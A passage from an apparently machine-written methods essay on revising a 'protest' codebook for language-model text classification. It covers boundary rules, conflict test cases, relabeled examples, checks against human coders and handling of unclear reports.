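It is also unclear whether people can still use codebooks revised in this way. Zeyu He and colleagues suggest that the wording that works best for a model may be harder for a person to read, but they did not test this. Nakamura and colleagues found that one text could help both, but people had written that text. Whether people can use the codebook matters because researchers check models against labels from human coders, and the check is of little use if the coders can't apply the codebook.

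### Specifying "protest" from start to finish

Suppose a political scientist wants to know whether peaceful protests reduce a government's vote share, and has a model fine-tuned on the Crowd Counting Consortium's data. The category in that data includes violent protests, rallies in support of a cause and online protests, all of which the political scientist's category should exclude.

The work begins with the boundaries. Halterman and Keith suggest that a codebook should cover every aspect that experts in the field consider relevant, and the differences between the four projects are a ready-made checklist. An entry in roughly the format that Halterman and Keith recommend might look like this:

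| Part | Text |
| --- | --- |
| PROTEST | Three or more people gather in public to oppose a government or its policies, and none of them uses violence. |
| Include | Gatherings that the police attack, if the participants stay peaceful. |
| Exclude | Rallies in support of a government or policy, strikes without a gathering, and online campaigns. |
| Mixed cases | If some participants in a peaceful march later injure people or damage property, use NOT PROTEST. |
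| NOT PROTEST | The report shows that at least one condition for PROTEST is missing. |
| UNCLEAR | The report does not give enough information to decide, for example about who started the violence. |

The last two labels have their own conditions because the vague "other" category caused many of the errors in the Pakistan data. The political scientist has to make these choices personally, since a model can't reliably determine which boundary the study needs. Two colleagues should then label a sample independently, using only the written entry. If they disagree about the same kind of report, the entry needs another rule.

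Next come the cases where the old and new meanings part.

| Report | Old category | New category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 people march peacefully against a tax | Protest | PROTEST |
| Police fire tear gas at peaceful marchers | Protest | PROTEST |
| Marchers smash shop windows | Protest | NOT PROTEST |
| Supporters rally for the president | Protest, labeled "rally" | NOT PROTEST |
| Activists hold a protest online | Protest | NOT PROTEST |

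Only the last three reports can show which meaning a model is using, and a random sample may contain few like them. If violent events make up 5% of the documents, as in the simulation, a model that doesn't apply the rule on violence can still label 95% of them correctly and produce an estimate with the wrong sign. The political scientist therefore has to look for these cases deliberately, perhaps among the reports that several models label differently.

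The labeled examples have to change along with the definition. A report in the old data about smashed windows has to be relabeled NOT PROTEST before it is used in a prompt or a training set, because Mishra and colleagues found that models follow the examples' old labels when these conflict with a new definition. It also helps to include pairs, such as the same march with and without a sentence about broken windows, much as PolicyShiftGuard's training paired one image with two policies. If people write additional examples, their instructions should include varied samples. Otherwise every new protest report may start with "Hundreds marched", just as the duration questions started with "How long".

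Before using the model, the political scientist tests it on conflict cases that appeared in neither the prompt nor the training data. This checks the boundary that moved, which a test with swapped label names does not. Suppose there are 100 such cases and the model gives the new label to 14 of 40 violent protests, 36 of 40 supportive rallies and 18 of 20 online protests. Definition adherence is 68%, but the separate counts are more useful because they show that the model has learned to exclude rallies but still labels most violent protests as protests, the mistake that reversed the simulated result.

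The two colleagues can help find the cause by labeling the same 40 violent protests from the codebook. If they agree with each other and not with the model, the model is probably the cause and needs more relabeled examples, or a separate program to apply the rule on violence. If they disagree with each other, the rule needs rewriting.

Either change calls for a new test on fresh documents. By Tai and Li's rough calculation, the test can reliably detect an improvement only if the change corrects at least about eight documents. If the error affects 5% of reports, the test needs about 160 random reports, or far fewer if the political scientist again selects conflict cases.

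Some reports will stay unclear no matter how the guidelines are worded. Nakamura and colleagues advise against forcing these into a category, and suggest calculating the result twice, once counting all of them as protests and once counting none. If 150 of 1,000 reports clearly describe protests and 40 are unclear, the share of protests is between 15% and 19%.
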